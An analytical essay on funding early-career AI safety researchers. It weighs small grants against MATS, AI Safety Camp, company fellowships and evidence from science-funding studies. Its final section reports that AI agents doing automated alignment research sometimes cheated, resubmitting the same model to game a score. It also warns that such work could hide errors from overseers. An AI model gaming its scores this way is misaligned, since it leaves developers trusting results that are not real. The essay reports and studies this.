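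People who knew the field well had also recommended or mentored several of these grantees. Hubinger backed both Wentworth and Timaeus, but when he recommended a grant to another researcher on Manifund, he wrote that independent alignment work without any mentorship "doesn't have a fantastic track record". He made an exception because that applicant had done good work before and someone he trusted had vouched for them.

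## How do small grants compare with other ways of paying for research?

Given Hubinger's doubts about people who work without a mentor, a donor could pay for places in a mentored programme instead of making small grants. A donor could also give the money to a university lab, or leave the funding of newcomers to the fellowships that AI companies now run. To find out which option does the most good, someone would have to follow similar people through each one, judge their work by the same standard and add up each option's full cost.

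US universities usually charge funders extra for buildings and administration. *Indirect costs and scientific impact at NIMH* (Perlis, 2025) examined 5,143 projects funded by the US National Institute of Mental Health and found an average surcharge of 47.9%. At that rate, research with direct costs of $43,000 (the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant) costs the funder about $63,600. Projects with higher surcharges led to modestly more publications, so some of this money may buy something useful. A stipend has no surcharge, but the grantee has to do without a university's facilities or pay for replacements.

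The best way to compare stipends with programme places would be to take perhaps 200 applicants who would accept either, randomly give half of them stipends and half programme places, and have reviewers judge everyone's work three years later without knowing who got which. No published study seems to have made such a comparison for AI safety.

### What MATS reports

MATS, a mentored programme, reports in a 2026 call for applicants that it has trained more than 500 researchers, who have co-written over 200 papers with more than 12,300 citations. Of those who finished before 2025, 80% work directly on AI safety or security and 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active.

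Ryan Kidd, answering donors' questions for MATS, called it the largest research fellowship in AI safety and put the cost of each additional fellow in 2026 at $40,800. That is slightly less than the fund's average grant, but it pays for much less time. A 12-week fellowship costs $3,400 a week, while a $43,000 grant spread over six months costs about $1,650 a week. A donor who chooses MATS therefore has to believe that a week with a mentor and colleagues is worth about two weeks of working alone, which seems plausible for most newcomers.

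The cost per fellow may have risen since then. For the winter 2027 programme, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month in computing power for technical work. A fellow who used the whole allowance would cost about $62,000 over 12 weeks, before housing, meals and travel. Many mentors are paid by companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the programme's cost per fellow probably leaves out much of the value of their time.

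In a 2025 alumni survey, 32 of the 123 MATS respondents credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Someone who works alone on a grant can improve their skills, but will find it harder to get the other benefits. The survey was voluntary and probably attracted the more successful alumni, so these answers are best read as an upper limit on what the programme achieves.

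In an earlier survey, 10% of alumni told MATS that the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. Raw publication counts are less helpful because cohorts have had different amounts of time to publish. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* finds at least one publication for 26 of 42 fellows in one cohort and 12 of 87 in a cohort about 18 months later, which had had only about six months to publish.

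### Would they have got there anyway?

In an analysis of its selection records, MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers. With about one offer for every 18 applicants, MATS can choose people who already have research experience and good references, many of whom might have found safety jobs without the programme.

The table shows how much this matters if MATS spends $40,800 on each of 100 fellows and 80 of them end up working in AI safety.

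| Fellows who would have entered the field anyway | Additional people in the field | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | $68,000 |
| 40 | 40 | $102,000 |
| 60 | 20 | $204,000 |
| 75 | 5 | $816,000 |

All four rows fit the 80% figure equally well. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* gives a rough idea of what an additional researcher is worth. The median answers from its 50 respondents, who had experience in alignment or grantmaking, imply a value of $125,000 for one more researcher from a programme like MATS. At that value, MATS breaks even if 47 of the 100 would have entered the field anyway. However, the estimates varied widely, and the survey asked about a typical extra graduate. One commenter objected that the next person MATS admits will usually be weaker than a typical graduate, and will often have spent hundreds of hours preparing at someone else's expense.

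MATS could learn more about whether its programme works by comparing its fellows with the 63 or so people on its 2026 waiting list. Those people came close to an offer, and the selection process seems too imprecise for small differences in rank to mean much. In three earlier cohorts, applicants' records and test scores explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A timed coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. If 80% of the fellows and 60% of the waiting list were working in AI safety three years later, that would be fairly good evidence that the programme had helped. With groups this small, a difference of much less than 20 percentage points could easily be chance. Some people on the list will also have received late offers or joined another fellowship, which would make the programme look less useful than it is.

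Grants have the same selection problem, and the two records overlap. Apollo Research and Timaeus appear among both MATS's successes and Manifund's best grants, so a donor who read both lists might count each organisation twice. The Long-Term Future Fund also helped pay for MATS, so some of MATS's achievements are partly the fund's.

The fund's managers made a direct comparison for only one applicant, the Stanford master's student. They compared him with the MATS graduates who would have barely qualified for their funding. According to *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*, they preferred him because he was better at working out his own strategic direction and staying motivated. Those are the qualities someone without a mentor needs most, so the two kinds of funding may suit different people.

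### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp is a cheaper programme that puts newcomers into project teams with a research mentor for a few weeks. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* is more useful than a list of alumni jobs because it tries to estimate who would have entered the field without the camp. Arb surveyed participants, looked up the careers of 101 people from three camps, and considered whether those who did more AI safety research afterwards would have succeeded anyway. It concluded that 5% to 10% of participants plausibly become researchers because of the camp.

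A rate of 5% to 10% among 101 people means five to ten researchers, so two or three wrong guesses would change the result a lot. The organisers estimate that the programme cost $600 to $3,000 per participant, or $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. Dividing $600 by 10% and $3,000 by 5% gives a wider range of $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher.

The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and both of Arb's directors had attended the camp. The directors left the investigation to Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp. Holton calculated that $1 million would buy about 333 years of good research, assuming that each new researcher costs $30,000 and does the equivalent of ten years of it. But such figures are hard to compare between programmes that take people at different stages. A camp may persuade a student to consider AI safety, a grant may then pay for six months of study,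 and MATS may then lead to a job. Each programme could count the same researcher as its own result, and that person might not have become a researcher without all three.

### Company fellowships

OpenAI (2026) is running a pilot fellowship for outside researchers from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. It gives them a monthly stipend, computing power, mentors and the option of a desk in Berkeley among other fellows. Fellows must produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. The fellowship provides much more support than a typical small grant, over a similar length of time.

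The fellowship also narrows what people are likely to work on. OpenAI's priority areas include safety evaluation, robustness, the oversight of AI agents and severe misuse. The list isn't exhaustive, but OpenAI says it is especially interested in work with a strong empirical basis. Someone like Wentworth or Kosoy, who may spend a year on definitions and proofs, would probably fit badly, as would someone whose project is to investigate OpenAI. Applicants also need to be able to wait, since applications closed on 3 May and OpenAI promised answers by 25 July.

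OpenAI's fellows get credits to use its models but no access to its internal systems. Under Anthropic's fellowship, by contrast, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) retrained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet been through most of the company's alignment training, for *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. An independent researcher couldn't have bought that access with a grant of any size, so a stipend is a poor substitute for this kind of fellowship when the research depends on unreleased models.

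### Long funding for people

Economists have studied funding in other sciences, where the data are much better. Nearly everyone in these studies worked for an institution, so the results apply only partly to independent researchers.

Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) compared two ways of supporting biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large US charity, funds scientists for five years at a time, is lenient at the first review, and lets them change direction. The NIH mostly gives shorter grants for specific projects and is less forgiving when they fail. The study compared 73 Hughes scientists with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes, and adjusted for differences in their earlier work.

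The Hughes scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their work from before their appointment. One would expect this pattern if secure funding led people to take more risks.

The study may overstate the effect, since Hughes also gave its scientists more money and may have spotted promise that their earlier papers didn't show. Even so, it supports both Hubinger's wish to give good researchers something like tenure and grants like Kosoy's, which provided two years of support. It doesn't support the usual six-month stipend, which resembles the short project grants in the comparison group. All the Hughes scientists had university laboratories and excellent records, so the study doesn't show whether a fund should support a newcomer for five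 years. Doing so would also turn an inexpensive way to try out a researcher into a very expensive one.

### Grant size and team size

*Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) compared the size of university researchers' grants from Canada's natural sciences council with how many papers they published and how often those papers were cited. Researchers with more money did better, but funding accounted for at most 28% of the differences between them. Impact also rose more slowly than funding, so larger grants achieved less per dollar.

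Suppose a researcher's impact grows with the square root of their funding. Giving one researcher $100,000 instead of $50,000 then achieves 41% more, while giving the extra $50,000 to a second, equally good researcher achieves 100% more. Splitting the money is still better if the second researcher is half as good, since it achieves 50% more, but not if they are a third as good, since it then achieves only 33% more. A 2025 review, *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, explains why this is a concern: a few scientists produce a very large share of important results, and their past work helps to identify them.

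A bigger problem with applying the Canadian result to small grants is that the grants in the study paid for the running costs of research, while universities paid the professors' salaries. A professor whose grant is halved runs fewer experiments, but a researcher whose stipend is halved may take another job and stop doing research. Fortin and Currie also saw signs that impact might not rise with funding until a grant reached roughly $16,000 to $25,000 a year, though they had too little data to be sure. The study is therefore better evidence for giving many people computing credits than for giving each of them half of what they need to live on.

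Some evidence also favours small teams. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) used citations to measure whether later work builds on a paper alone or on the older ideas behind it. Their index is

*D* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*),

where *a* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* the number that cite both, and *c* the number that cite only the references. If *a* is 8, *b* is 2 and *c* is 10, then *D* is 0.3. A high score means that the paper has partly replaced what came before it. The study covered 65 million papers, patents and software projects. As *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019) summarises it, teams of three or fewer more often introduced new ideas and drew on older, less popular work, while large teams more often developed recent, prominent ideas.

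This finding fits the hope that small grants will pay for research that institutions neglect. But the index measures whether a paper displaced older work, which a paper can do without making AI any safer. Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli have argued that the index is biased because scientists' reference lists have grown longer over time. The finding is also about team size rather than employer. Most small teams in the data belonged to universities or companies, and a three-person team at a nonprofit counts as small just as Wentworth and Lorell do.

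Hobbhahn wanted to fund groups of up to five people, but slightly larger groups may have advantages. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* reviews studies that find research groups need about five to eight members to work well, with no conclusive evidence that growing further makes them more efficient.

### Applicants on either side of the line

Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) studied how much an NIH grant adds to a scientist's output, using a method that a small fund could copy. They compared applicants whose scores fell just above the funding line with those just below it, because grant winners as a whole were probably better scientists to begin with. The two groups near the line should be much alike, so a sudden difference in their later output is probably due to the money. The data covered proposals from 1980 to 2000, according to *The Effects of Research & Development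 Funding on Scientific Productivity*.

Funders don't always follow the line exactly, so the method corrects for exceptions:

effect of a grant = (difference in results) / (difference in the chance of getting a grant).

Suppose that 60% of applicants just above a fund's cutoff are doing useful safety research three years later, compared with 45% of those just below it. If 90% of the first group and 10% of the second got grants, the effect of a grant is the 15-point difference in outcomes divided by the 0.8 difference in grant rates, or about 19 percentage points.

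Jacob and Lefgren found that a standard NIH grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only about one more publication over five years, an increase of 7%. They suspected that many rejected scientists had found money elsewhere. In a companion study of postdoctoral fellowships, which are closer to small grants, they found an increase of about 20%. An independent researcher has fewer other funders to turn to than a professor, so a grant might make a bigger difference to whether they do research at all.

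Comparing applicants on either side of the funding line works less well when staff use their own judgement. Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, studied the same type of fellowship and found that NIH staff often skipped applicants with good scores and funded others with worse ones, so the two groups were no longer comparable. Reviewers' scores also predicted who would later win NIH research grants better than the staff's choices did, which is a reason for small funds to be careful about overruling their evaluators.

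The Long-Term Future Fund's records would have a similar weakness. Its managers knew the threshold when they scored an application, so a manager who wanted to approve a grant could give it a slightly higher score. But the threshold rose from 2.0 to 2.5 in November 2022, so an applicant who scored 2.3 in September would have got a grant and a similar applicant in December wouldn't. Comparing what happened to these two groups would be a better test, as long as the managers hadn't changed how they scored.

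At the period's average pace, the managers would have made about 200 grants by that point in the year. The new threshold would have ruled out 28% of them, or about 56 people. With another 56 rejected applicants for comparison, a reviewer could reliably detect only a difference of about 26 percentage points or more. The collapse of FTX also complicates the comparison, because the people the fund rejected that winter had fewer alternatives than usual. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* (Saygitov, 2014) compared winners and losers of Russian medical grants, and had even fewer winners to study among the more junior applicants, only 24 of 149.

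A fund that still takes applications could get better evidence on what its grants achieve by choosing by lottery among applicants whose scores are too close to separate, and telling everyone in advance. It would also need permission to contact rejected applicants a few years later, which it could request in one sentence on the application form. Many of the real cases behind *The Grant Decision Boundary* would have suited such a lottery. The results would apply only to borderline grants, but those are the grants that a new donation pays for. The sample could still miss a rare, very large success.

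### What automated research changes

All of this evidence comes from research that people did mostly by hand. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how well AI agents can do one kind of alignment research by themselves. They chose ten known problems in small language models, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways to retrain the model, tried them for about 30 minutes at a time and learned from each other's scores.

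Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* mainly measures how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score each method closed. On deception, it reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the methods that six experienced researchers proposed closed 20% on average. Across the study, 28 researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven problems that people attempted. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

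The comparison wasn't fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people submitted an idea without being able to test and improve it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. More surprisingly, though, the agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea than when they chose their own, which suggests that human direction adds little to this sort of task.

An independent researcher can afford to run these agents. Each costs about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960. If each also kept one GPU busy at an illustrative $2.50 an hour, that would add $600. The total of $1,560 is about a quarter of the median grant in Manifund's latest regranting cycle, and $360 more than one of the human researchers could earn for eight hours. Anthropic has released the software, so a person with a stipend and a few thousand dollars for computing can now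 test more ideas in a week than Bloom could have tried in several months of his 2023 grant.

These results concern problems that already have good tests. The study was originally called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Its new title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the results more fairly. Much alignment research has no score to improve. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that automated research on such questions could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then wrongly believe their next model was safe.

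Checking automated alignment research is already difficult. Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes runs that each produced a couple of hundred sets of jargon-filled code changes, which often left researchers with a wrong impression. The agents also sometimes cheated, or raised a score in ways that missed the point of the task. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually an agent resubmitting the same model to try for a luckier score. Anthropic expects the main difficulty in alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing good tests. One person can do a lot of that design work, and a small fund could pay for it.

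Newcomers may lose more than they gain from AI tools. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They expected demand for junior people who mainly carry out technical work to fall within two to five years, and they wanted people with good judgement about which research is worth doing. Experienced engineers got more out of AI tools because they could tell when the code was bad, while beginners often accepted it. The interviewees' expectations weren't based on measurements of jobs, but AI agents have improved since the interviews.

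An AI agent may now be able to repeat a published experiment in a day. This undermines a common kind of career-transition grant, which pays someone to spend four months learning machine learning and repeating such an experiment. The newcomer could still learn from doing it slowly, but the next funder or employer will learn much less about them from the finished copy than they would have in 2023. A fund could instead ask grantees to find out where an agent's research went wrong and defend their answer to an experienced researcher, but most small grants don't include a mentor's time.
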